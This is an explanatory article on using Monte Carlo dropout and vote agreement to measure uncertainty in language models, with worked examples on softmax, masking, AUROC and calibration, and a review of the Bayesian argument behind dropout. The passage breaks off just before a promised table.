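# Monte Carlo dropout and vote agreement as measures of uncertainty in language models

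## What are dropout, token sampling and model uncertainty?

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how far to trust the output of a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. A user runs the network K times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and looks at how much the outputs vary. For a language model, the outputs are written answers, and the simplest measure of variation is vote agreement, the share of the K answers that match the most common one. If eight of ten answers are "Paris", agreement is 0.8.

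Whether that 0.8 means an 80% chance that Paris is right depends on why the other two runs came out differently. The difference could come from dropout, which randomly switches off units, or from token sampling, the random draw by which language models usually pick their words. Token sampling happens whether or not any units are off.

### From scores to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a likelier next token. Logits can have any size and sign, so a function known as the softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

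P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at .665, .245 and .090. Only the gaps between logits matter: a lead of one point always makes a token about 2.7 times as likely as its rival.

The program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given everything before it. An early pick changes the context for all later ones, so two runs that differ at the third word may continue differently to the end. Long answers also rarely repeat word for word. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each of 100 steps,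 random sampling picks it every time in only about 37% of runs. Methods that count agreement therefore usually compare final answers ("Paris", "18") and ignore the wording that led to them.

### Picking the token

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, with no randomness. If the weights are fixed, the same prompt gives the same answer every time, unless small rounding differences in the hardware change it.

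Searching for the most probable continuation works badly for long free text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that it made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeat the same phrase. When they instead drew tokens at random from the model's full probabilities, the text became incoherent. They attributed this to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together have enough probability to make a passage incoherent.

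Two settings tame the draw. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax, so that zᵢ becomes zᵢ/T. A T below 1 widens the gaps and favours the leading token, while a T above 1 narrows them and spreads probability more evenly. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed and which many programs list as "top-p", cuts the tail off. It keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, rescales those so that they add up to 1, and draws from them alone. Here is what each setting does to the toy vocabulary:

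| Setting | A (logit 2) | B (logit 1) | C (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | .867 | .117 | .016 |
| T = 1 | .665 | .245 | .090 |
| T = 2 | .506 | .307 | .186 |
| T = 1, nucleus 0.9 | .731 | .269 | 0 |

In the last row, A and B together reach .910, which passes the 0.9 threshold, so the nucleus excludes C and A's share becomes .665/.910 = .731. Temperature can change which tokens the nucleus keeps. At T = 2, A and B together reach only about .81, so a 0.9 nucleus would also keep C.

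Token A is the most likely token in every row, and the model's weights never change, but a single draw gives a different token about 13 times in 100 at T = 0.5 and about 49 times in 100 at T = 2. The amount of disagreement among sampled answers therefore depends partly on settings chosen by the person running the model, which makes it harder to interpret as the model's uncertainty. The usual settings also vary a good deal. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, followed the developers' recommendations for three open models, using T = 1 with no nucleus cut for gpt-oss-20b, and T = 0.6 with a 0.95 nucleus for Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B.

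Sampling also made voting possible. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled many such chains for each question and took the most common final answer. They called this self-consistency, and expected it to work because correct chains tend to agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones, even when their reasoning differs. On a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, rose from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. The vote was meant to improve the answer, so using the size of the majority as a measure of confidence needs separate evidence.

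### Dropout in training

Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting, not to measure uncertainty. A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) gave the full account in *Dropout*.

For each training example, dropout sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p, independently of the rest. One such random draw is called a mask. The remaining "thinned" network computes an output, and the training algorithm measures the error and adjusts only that network's weights. The next example gets a new mask. Srivastava and colleagues proposed that groups of units in an ordinary network can learn to correct one another's mistakes in ways that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. In their explanation, dropout makes this less effective because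 any unit may be missing, so each unit has to be useful in many combinations. The features they saw in small image networks were consistent with this.

Dropout reduced errors more on some tasks than on others. On handwritten digits, the best comparable networks without dropout had an error rate of about 1.60%, compared with 1.35% with dropout. On sorting newswire articles by topic, the error rate fell from 31.05% to 29.62%, a much smaller proportional improvement. In tests on the digits, the benefit grew with the size of the training set up to a point and then declined, because a network with enough examples overfits less even without dropout.

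Masking creates a bookkeeping problem. If a fifth of the units are off during training and none are off afterwards, the next layer suddenly receives larger inputs than any it has met. The usual cure is to divide the surviving values by 1 − p while training. A unit with value h then passes on

h / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and 0 with probability p

and the average is h, as it would be with no mask at all. With p = 0.2, a unit whose value is 4 passes on 5 in four cases out of five and 0 in the fifth, which averages 4. Srivastava and colleagues mostly did it the other way round, leaving the training values alone and shrinking the weights afterwards. The two versions have the same effect, as Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out. Readers who go back to the 2014 paper should know that its p is the probability of keeping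 a unit. Here p is always the probability of zeroing one, which is also the convention in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks.

The survey also covers a variant, DropConnect, which zeroes individual weights instead of whole units. A unit then stays in the network but loses some of its incoming connections.

Dropout is normally turned off after training. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ possible thinned networks, all sharing the same weights, which is too many to run and average. The full network, with the rescaling in place, approximates that average in a single pass. Srivastava and colleagues tested this approximation on the digit task by averaging the predictions of k randomly masked networks for each image. They needed about k = 50 to match one pass of the full network, and using more masks gave a slightly better result, but the difference was well within the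 noise. Leaving dropout on would have taken fifty times the computation for the same accuracy. Software therefore turns it off by default in evaluation mode, where PyTorch's *Dropout* layer passes its input through unchanged, according to its documentation.

### Leaving the masks on

Monte Carlo dropout reverses that default by keeping the masks on at inference, when the trained network answers new inputs. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Each input is run several times with a fresh mask, and the average of the outputs is the prediction, while their spread measures uncertainty. "Monte Carlo" is the general name in statistics for estimating a quantity from repeated random draws. A network trained with dropout needs no change, and the runs can go in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani argued that the masked networks approximate draws from a Bayesian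 posterior, the range of weights that the training data leave plausible. In a language model, the cleanest version uses greedy decoding, so that only the masks can make the runs disagree. At a temperature above zero, token sampling also causes disagreement, and the vote count combines the two effects.

### Model uncertainty and data uncertainty

Gal and Ghahramani wanted to measure model uncertainty, which is the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data could remove. Data uncertainty is the spread in the right answers themselves, which more training data would not remove. Researchers often call model uncertainty "epistemic" and data uncertainty "aleatoric".

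Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, have a neat pair of examples. Someone about to toss a coin cannot say whether it will land heads or tails, and no amount of study will help. Someone with no Swahili who has to guess whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" may be just as unsure, but a dictionary settles it. The odds are fifty-fifty in both cases and the number alone does not tell them apart. They also borrow a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% on so little data that the 20% is itself a guess. (Their own use of the phrase "model uncertainty" is narrower and covers only the choice of model type. What more data would fix, they call approximation uncertainty.)

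A language model meets both kinds of uncertainty. If it is asked to name a city in France, its answers may vary because dozens are correct, not because it lacks knowledge. If it is asked for the birth year of a minor poet who barely appears in its training text, its answers may vary just as widely because it has little information about the poet. One pass through the softmax gives a single set of probabilities in either case. Those probabilities can also be too high. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a classifier that assigns probability 1 to a class for an input far from its training data, only because the curve it fitted keeps rising beyond that data.

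The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the problem is described. "What time does the pharmacy close?" has no single right answer until someone specifies which pharmacy. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two overlapping groups of data points that separate cleanly after a second measurement is added, so the uncertainty was irreducible only under the original description. According to *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowing.

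The distinction still affects what to do next. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends looking up documents or training the model further when it lacks knowledge, and abstaining when the question is ambiguous. Asking the user what they meant would often be better than abstaining.

### Two tests of an uncertainty score

Some methods, such as vote agreement, assign a confidence to every answer. There are two common ways to check these confidences against answers whose correctness is known, and they can give very different results.

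AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence (or, equivalently, lower uncertainty) than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. If three right answers have confidences of .9, .8 and .6 and two wrong ones have .7 and .5, five of the six right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50% on average. Changing the scores without changing their order does not affect AUROC.

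Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. By the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 about 80 should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

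ECE = Σ (answers in bin / N) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Zero is perfect. The figure depends somewhat on how researchers draw the bins. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense illustrate the limits of calibration with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 50% because the score doesn't help find the wrong answers. The opposite can also happen. Suppose five right answers have a confidence of 0.95 and five wrong ones have 0.85. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 100%, but ECE is 0.45, mostly because the wrong answers were given an 85% chance of being right.

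Real models show the same split. For free-form questions, Xie and colleagues asked each of five open models whether its own answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. Gemma3 4B had an AUROC of 77.5% and an ECE of .411 on trivia questions. Qwen3 4B had nearly the same AUROC on grade-school maths, 77.3%, but an ECE of only .069. Some of the difference in ECE comes from the tasks, since Qwen3 got 92% of the maths right and Gemma3 only 53% of the trivia, and overconfidence adds little to ECE when a model is nearly always correct. Even so, a respectable AUROC is almost no indication of whether answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

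Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Given a few hundred questions with known answers, one can fit a rising curve that maps raw scores to observed accuracy without changing their ranking. Such a curve can't fix a score that ranks right and wrong answers at random. Vote agreement is also limited as a probability because five votes allow only the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Del and colleagues cite this coarseness as one reason for judging agreement by AUROC instead of calibration.

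## How does random masking make one model give different answers?

Greedy decoding gives the same answer to a prompt every time unless the network changes. Random masking changes the network slightly before each run by turning off some of its units, which shifts the logits. If the shift is large enough to give a different token the highest logit, the model outputs that token instead, and the text differs from there on.

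For a question with a short answer, the whole procedure is:

1. Draw a mask for the layers that have dropout.
2. Run the masked network on the prompt, with the surviving values divided by 1 − p as in training.
3. Decode greedily to the end of the text.
4. Extract the final answer and put it in a standard form, so that "18", "18.0" and "eighteen" count as the same.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are K answers, with a new mask each time.
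6. Count the answers. The most common one is the majority answer, and its share of the K votes is the vote agreement.

There is no standard number of runs (K). The benchmark in *probly* (2026), which compares several uncertainty methods, uses 100 runs at p = 0.5. Studies with long written answers usually use fewer.

Counting votes works only if answers can match exactly, and whole sentences rarely do. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, faced this problem with a translation model. They produced one translation per mask using beam search, which tracks several likely partial sentences and involves no random draw. They then compared every pair of translations with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share, and added up (1 − BLEU)² over the pairs. A high total means the masks led to very different sentences. Instead of a majority answer, they chose the translation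 most like the others. The drawback is that two good translations in different words count as partial disagreement.

### Sixteen masks on one input

A small network can show how masks change an answer. Suppose it has to choose between A and B, and its last layer has four units. For one input, the units add +2, +1, −1.5 and −0.8 to A's lead over B. A constant bias, which masking doesn't affect, adds another +0.1. With every unit on, A leads by 0.8, so the network always chooses A.

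Each unit can be on or off, so there are 2⁴ = 16 masks:

| Units left on | A's lead over B | Answer | Chance of this mask at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +0.1 | A | 0.01% |
| +2 | +2.1 | A | 0.09% |
| +1 | +1.1 | A | 0.09% |
| −1.5 | −1.4 | B | 0.09% |
| −0.8 | −0.7 | B | 0.09% |
| +2, +1 | +3.1 | A | 0.81% |
| +2, −1.5 | +0.6 | A | 0.81% |
| +2, −0.8 | +1.3 | A | 0.81% |
| +1, −1.5 | −0.4 | B | 0.81% |
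| +1, −0.8 | +0.3 | A | 0.81% |
| −1.5, −0.8 | −2.2 | B | 0.81% |
| +2, +1, −1.5 | +1.6 | A | 7.29% |
| +2, +1, −0.8 | +2.3 | A | 7.29% |
| +2, −1.5, −0.8 | −0.2 | B | 7.29% |
| +1, −1.5, −0.8 | −1.2 | B | 7.29% |
| all four | +0.8 | A | 65.61% |

The leads in the table omit the division by 1 − p. Including it would scale up the units' contributions but would not change the winner in any row.

At p = 0.5 all 16 masks are equally likely. A wins under ten of them, so over many runs it gets 62.5% of the votes. At p = 0.1 the masks that switch off few units are much more common, and A's share rises to 83.6%. The network and the input are the same in both cases, so the share depends partly on the chosen dropout rate.

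All six masks that give B switch off at least one of the two units that favour A. They can reverse the result because A's lead of 0.8 is left over after larger contributions mostly cancel: 3 points for A and 2.3 against, plus the bias. The vote under masking therefore depends on the individual contributions as well as the size of the lead. If the four units had instead added 0.175 each, the lead would still be 0.8, but no mask could reverse it, and A would win every vote at any dropout rate. Sampling the answer at a temperature of 1 would not distinguish the two networks, because a lead of 0.8 gives A a probability of 69% in both.

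A real language model has too many possible masks to list. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the feed-forward part of each (described below) has 768 outputs. Masking those outputs involves 9,216 units and 2⁹²¹⁶ possible masks, so the K runs are a tiny random sample. In the toy network at p = 0.1, about two runs in three use all four units. In GPT-2 at the same rate, each run loses about 920 units, and the chance of losing none is practically zero, so every vote comes from a network with units missing. If the answers still agree, the many small losses largely cancel or are too small to change the leading token. The contributions in a deep network also do not simply add up, because each layer responds to the output of the layers below, so the only way to learn what a mask does is to run the network with it.

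### Units, weights and where the masks sit

The variant called DropConnect masks single weights. In the notation of *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), slightly adapted, a layer with inputs h, weights W and bias b computes

unit mask: z = f(W(m ⊙ h) + b)

weight mask: z = f((M ⊙ W)h + b)

where f is the layer's activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The mask m has one 0 or 1 for each input unit, and M has one for each weight. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs needs 768 random draws for a unit mask and about 2.4 million for a weight mask.

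In the toy network, the first unit might give A its two-point advantage by adding 1.5 to A's logit and taking 0.5 from B's. A unit mask removes both effects or neither, while a weight mask can also remove just one, so the unit contributes 2, 1.5, 0.5 or 0 to A's lead. With two weights for each of the four units, there would be 256 possible weight masks, compared with 16 unit masks. Unit masking is the special case of weight masking in which all the weights leaving a unit are set to zero together.

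*DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks* (Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping weight masks on at inference, and reported better predictions and uncertainty estimates than earlier methods. DropConnect is harder to implement than ordinary dropout because it needs new versions of the layers themselves, whereas ordinary dropout is a ready-made step that works between most layers (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

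Where the mask is applied also matters. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of two-part blocks. The attention part lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each vector separately. Each part adds its result to a running vector that passes up the stack. At the top, a final layer turns that vector into logits.

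Wu, Feng and Shao (2020), in *Generating Diverse Translation from Model Distribution with Dropout*, list the usual places for dropout in a transformer: after the embedding (the step that turns tokens into vectors), after attention and after the feed-forward part. Masking the output of an attention or feed-forward part deletes some of what that part would have added to the running vector, but leaves what was already there intact. A mask low in the stack affects every layer above it, while a mask just before the final layer, as in the toy example, changes only how the finished vector becomes logits. Masking just before the final layer also takes the least compute, because the layers below need to run only once for as long as the K texts are identical. Many implementations of current models have dropout in only a few places, according to Jung (2026), in *Dropout-GRPO*.

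Wu and colleagues measured what happens when masks cover more of a Chinese-to-English translation model. They froze the trained weights and let further training adjust only the dropout rates, in three of the decoder's layers, in the whole decoder (the half that writes the translation), or in the decoder and the encoder (the half that reads the source) together. A separate setting pushed the rates up or down. They scored quality by BLEU against human translations and similarity by BLEU between the model's own outputs, both on a scale of 0 to 100:

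| Masked parts | Quality, mild setting | Similarity, mild setting | Quality, strong setting | Similarity, strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder layers 1–3 | 42.5 | 81.0 | 41.3 | 62.2 |
| Whole decoder | 42.3 | 75.9 | 38.2 | 49.7 |
| Encoder and decoder | 42.2 | 69.8 | 32.7 | 38.0 |

In the mild setting, wider masking made the translations clearly more varied with almost no loss of quality. In the strong setting, it lowered quality by almost nine points. The rows differ in dropout rate as well as location, because training tended to raise the rates when it had more parts to adjust. Still, "dropout at inference" covers procedures that produce very different amounts of disagreement, so a reported agreement score means little without the dropout rate and the masked layers.

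### One mask per answer or a new one at every token

A language model runs once for each token it writes, which leaves a choice that does not arise for a network that classifies an image in one pass. The program can draw one mask and hold it until the answer is complete, or draw a new mask at every token. Only a held mask gives one fixed sub-network per answer.

Suppose there are only two masks, each equally likely. The network answers 18 under the first and 24 under the second. The first mask would also continue a "2" with a "0", and the second would continue a "1" with a "6". If the program keeps the same mask for the whole answer, half of the answers are 18 and half are 24. If it draws a new mask before the second digit, the answers are 18, 16, 20 and 24, a quarter each. Agreement over many runs falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and neither sub-network would give 16 or 20 by itself.

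Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, write the difference as two formulas. For an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, to a prompt x, they come to this:

held mask: P(answer) = average over m of [P(y₁ | x, m) × P(y₂ | x, y₁, m) × …]

new mask per token: P(answer) = [average over m of P(y₁ | x, m)] × [average over m of P(y₂ | x, y₁, m)] × …

The first formula averages over complete answers, each generated by a single network. The second averages over networks again at every token, so the two halves of a calculation can come from different networks.

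By default, a dropout layer in standard software draws a new mask at each pass, and within a pass it draws a separate mask for each token of the prompt. Programs also save intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so those saved results come from many different sub-networks. To keep one mask fixed, a program has to switch off the same units at every position in both the prompt and the answer.

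The case for holding the mask goes back to Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network reads text one symbol at a time and passes a hidden state from each step to the next:

hₜ = σ(xₜW + hₜ₋₁U + b)

Here xₜ is the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, W and U are weight matrices, and σ is the activation function. Researchers had found that dropout on the recurrent connection U ruined the network's memory, because new noise at each step built up over a long text. They therefore masked only inputs and outputs, with a new mask at each step. Gal and Ghahramani treated a mask as a random draw of the weights. The network uses the same W and U at every step, so one draw should serve for the whole sequence, including the recurrent connections. They masked words the same way, dropping either every instance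 of a word or none, so "the dog and the cat" could lose both instances of "the" but not just one.

They tested this on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The best earlier single network scored 78.4. Theirs scored 75.2 with the masks off at test time, and 73.4 when they averaged its predictions over 1,000 masks. Holding the mask accounts for only part of the gain, because they also masked more parts of the network and tuned another setting that the earlier work had left at zero.

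The theory does not settle whether to keep the same mask or redraw it at each step. Gal and Ghahramani note that if dropout is seen simply as an average over many networks, nothing requires the mask to stay the same from step to step. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) shows that masks redrawn at each step also fit the kind of Bayesian approximation that Gal and Ghahramani used. Keeping the same mask is the natural choice for someone who wants each vote to come from one network.

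In the nearest test on a recent language model, Yang and Zhang added small random offsets inside Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, and had it solve 500 competition maths problems. It got 46.4% right when the offsets stayed the same throughout each answer, and 40.2% when it got new offsets of the same size at every token, which also made consecutive steps of its reasoning less related. The test covers one model at one noise level and used offsets instead of masks, but the drop is what one would expect if changing the network halfway through a calculation does harm.

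Masks can be stored in little space. Yang and Zhang estimate that holding masks for a model with 7 billion weights would take about 14 gigabytes per user, which corresponds to a 16-bit number for every weight. But a mask over GPT-2's 9,216 feed-forward outputs fits in little more than a kilobyte. Jung avoids storing masks by saving the random number generator's seed, which takes a few bytes, and regenerating the mask when needed. The regenerated mask matches the original exactly only on the same hardware and software version.

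### Masks in models that reason without words

In an ordinary language model, both random masks and token sampling can make answers vary. A latent reasoning model feeds its last hidden vector back in as the next input several times, and only then writes an answer in tokens. The intermediate steps involve no token probabilities, so temperature and nucleus sampling can't vary them. If the model also writes its final answer greedily, every run is the same without random masks.

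Jung trained a latent reasoning model using a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem many times, here 32, and learns from the differences in success. Without dropout, the attempts were identical, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, stayed at 27.29%. Keeping one dropout mask throughout each attempt gave the model differences to learn from, and accuracy rose to 29.01%.

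*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, by You, Li and colleagues (2025), is the fullest study of masks as a way to get different answers from these models. Their main experiments used COCONUT and CODI, both built on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and CoLaR, built on a Llama model with about 1 billion. They later added Latent-SFT, also built on Llama, and two sizes of Render-of-Thought, with 2 and 4 billion weights. The main benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 test problems), a harder version of it with larger numbers, and 600 problems from MultiArith, which tests multi-step arithmetic.

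The researchers placed the masks after the feed-forward part of each block and left the prompt and the final answer unmasked. The description is unclear about whether a mask stays fixed for a whole run. The formula in the main text uses one masked set of weights throughout a run, but the pseudocode draws a new mask at each reasoning step. For comparison, the researchers also tried adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the reasoning vectors, with no masks on the network.

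Their main measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of N runs gives the right answer:

coverage = (problems with at least one right answer in N runs) / (all problems)

Coverage shows how widely the runs explore possible answers. It can't serve as a confidence score, because computing it requires knowing the correct answers, and a problem counts as solved even if only one of 64 runs answers it correctly.

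Coverage rose with N for both kinds of noise, but by less as N grew. Dropout did better than Gaussian noise at nearly every N when You and colleagues tuned each for the highest coverage at 64 runs. The gains varied widely between models. On GSM8K, Latent-SFT went from 44.5% in a single unmasked run to 64.9% coverage with 16 runs, while the larger Render-of-Thought model went only from 37.5% to 39.7%. The dropout rates that worked were also ten times higher for the models built on GPT-2 (0.1–0.3) than for those built on Llama (0.01–0.03), so the same p can disturb one network much more than another.

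They then tested how much diversity is useful. To measure diversity, they compared the reasoning vectors of every pair of runs at the same step, took 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and averaged over pairs, steps and problems. The score is 0 if the runs' vectors point the same way at every step. For COCONUT and CODI on GSM8K, coverage was highest at moderate diversity. Beyond that point, coverage fell sharply with dropout but stayed steady or improved with Gaussian noise. Heavier masking makes the runs differ more, but a growing share of the difference comes from broken reasoning.

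A separate test supports this. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GTS*, ran COCONUT 32 times per problem with masks on during the reasoning steps, and measured the probability of the first token of the right answer. At p = 0.1, the best of the 32 runs typically tripled the odds on that token compared with the unmasked network. At p = 0.5, the masks moved the model's probabilities over five times as far, but even the best run typically cut the odds on that token by more than half.

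Finding a right answer somewhere among the runs is also much easier than getting most runs to give it. You et al. compared a majority vote over COCONUT's masked runs with a learned scorer, a second network trained to recognise promising lines of reasoning. On GSM8K the vote was right 33.6% of the time and the scorer 35.4%. On the harder version the figures were 6.1% and 7.8%. (The number of runs per problem is given as 8 in the text but 32 in the table's caption.) Elsewhere they report that COCONUT's accuracy in a single unmasked run on GSM8K was 34.0%, so the vote brought no gain. Yet for 46.7% of the problems, at least one of just four runs gave the right answer, so on many problems the right answer appeared but lost the vote.

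*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found a similar split when comparing latent reasoning with reasoning in words. With 100 answers per problem, latent reasoning was more than 20% ahead in coverage but somewhat behind in majority voting.

You and colleagues also say that dropout captures model uncertainty and that Gaussian noise simulates data uncertainty, but they measured neither. They support the claim with a short derivation based on Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian reading of dropout, and with the observation that diversity stays about the same from one reasoning step to the next under dropout but fluctuates under Gaussian noise. They take the steadiness as a sign that the masks follow the model's own uncertainty. A plainer explanation is that dropout removes a fixed share of the values, so its effect scales with the size of the vectors, whereas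 Gaussian noise has the same size everywhere and disturbs small vectors more. Cosine measures only direction, so noise that scales with the vectors would look steady whether or not the model was unsure. Testing the claim would require checking whether the problems on which the masked runs disagree are also the ones the model gets wrong, for instance with AUROC, and the study reports no such check.

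## Are the masked models samples from a Bayesian posterior?

Gal and Ghahramani claim that masked networks approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior, based on a proof that training with dropout approximates a standard form of Bayesian inference. If the approximation is good, each masked network is one plausible fit to the training data, and the networks' predictions should differ where the data don't settle the answer. If it is poor, those differences may depend more on the dropout rate and the network's architecture than on missing knowledge.

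### The argument in steps

Bayesian inference considers every possible setting w of the weights and gives each one a probability. It starts from a prior, p(w), which holds before any data arrive, and updates it by how well each setting explains the data:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w)

The result is the posterior. To predict an answer y for a new input x, one averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their posterior probability:

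p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

With little data, many different settings fit about equally well, and their predictions differ. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the predictions converge, so model uncertainty falls, as it should.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) from a limited family, and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as the family allows. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as q puts probability where the posterior has little. Gal and Ghahramani applied this to dropout:

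1. Choose the family. Store one set of weights, M. To draw a network from q, set all the weights leaving a unit to zero with probability p, and otherwise keep their stored values. Each draw is M with a random mask on it.
2. Write down the objective. Minimising the divergence between q and the posterior is the same as minimising −E[log p(data | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior), where E is the average over draws from q. The first term penalises masked networks that fit the data badly, and the second penalises q for straying from the prior.
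3. Estimate the first term with one random mask per training example. This gives the ordinary training error under dropout.
4. Approximate the second term. With a Gaussian prior, it comes out nearly proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is the same as weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.
5. Predict by averaging the outputs of many masked networks, as an estimate of the integral above.

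Leaving out the biases, the objective becomes

loss = (1/N) Σ errorₙ + λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nτ)

Here N is the number of training examples, l is a constant that sets how strongly the prior favours small weights, and τ is the precision, or 1 divided by the variance of the noise in the answers. Training a network with dropout and weight decay minimises a loss of this form, even if the person training it didn't intend to do Bayesian inference.

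For a network that predicts a number, the total variance of a prediction is the variance across masks plus 1/τ. The variance across masks is meant to represent model uncertainty, and 1/τ represents data uncertainty.

### What the match requires

Dropout has to be on during training, because the loss in step 3 comes from the masks. The derivation does not apply if masks are added only after training, because the resulting q was never fitted to anything.

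The proof also assumes dropout before every layer of weights, but Gal and Ghahramani did not always do this. In their digit classifier, they masked only the input to the last layer, as was customary for image networks at the time. The other layers then have one fixed set of weights, as if the data had determined them exactly.

Weight decay also has to follow the formula. With p = 0.1 and l = τ = 1, λ should be 0.00045 for 1,000 training examples and 0.0000045 for 100,000. Adding data without lowering the weight decay in effect changes the prior or the assumed noise.

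Step 4 has a mathematical problem, because the divergence between q and a Gaussian prior is infinite. Under q, each weight is either exactly zero or exactly its stored value, while a Gaussian prior gives any single value a probability of zero. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a very narrow bell curve and assume that the layer has many units. The divergence still grows without limit as the curves narrow, but the part that grows does not depend on M, so it does not affect training. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, gives a neater solution. A computer can store only finitely many values for a weight, so one can replace the Gaussian with a prior over those values. The divergence is then finite, and the training of M is the same.

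A larger gap remains after that repair. Training optimizes for the best q in the family, but if the family is poor, even the best q can be far from the posterior.

### The evidence from 2016

Gal and Ghahramani's tests used small networks and data sets. In one, they trained a network on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii and had it predict values beyond the end of the record. With the masks off, the network predicted a value that made no sense, with high confidence. The average prediction was no better with the masks on, but predictions varied widely between runs, which was a sign that the average was unreliable.

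The spread of the masked models' predictions depended on the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. The spread kept growing with distance from the data under ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and passes positive ones unchanged, but stayed bounded under tanh, which flattens out at both ends. Gal and Ghahramani explain that the two functions correspond to different priors. That is consistent with the Bayesian reading, but most people choose an activation function because it trains well, not to express a belief about the world.

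They also compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten standard regression data sets. They scored each method by predictive log-likelihood, which is higher when the method gives more probability to the true answers. Dropout had the best score on all ten. On Boston house prices, with 506 examples, it scored −2.46, against −2.57 and −2.90 for the other two. A version with the dropout rate set to zero scored −2.59, so most of the advantage on that data set came from dropout. The scores also depend on τ, which the researchers tuned separately on held-out data, and they reflect the combined uncertainty rather than only the part that comes from the masks.

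### More data need not narrow the spread

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the distribution over masked networks need not do so. Suppose someone copies the whole training set many times and trains again with the same dropout rate and weight decay. Copying the data doesn't change the average loss at any setting of the weights, so the best weights and the spread across masks don't change either. But a Bayesian who received that much independent evidence would become far more certain.

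The smallest possible case makes the problem concrete. Let the model have one weight w and observe y = w plus noise with a variance of 1, and let the prior for w be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that the observations average 2 however many there are. The exact posterior then has a standard deviation of 1/√(N + 1). For dropout, the formulas for linear models in *Deep Insights* give a stored weight of m = 2N/(N + 1) and a standard deviation of m√(p(1 − p)) across masks. At p = 0.1 this gives:

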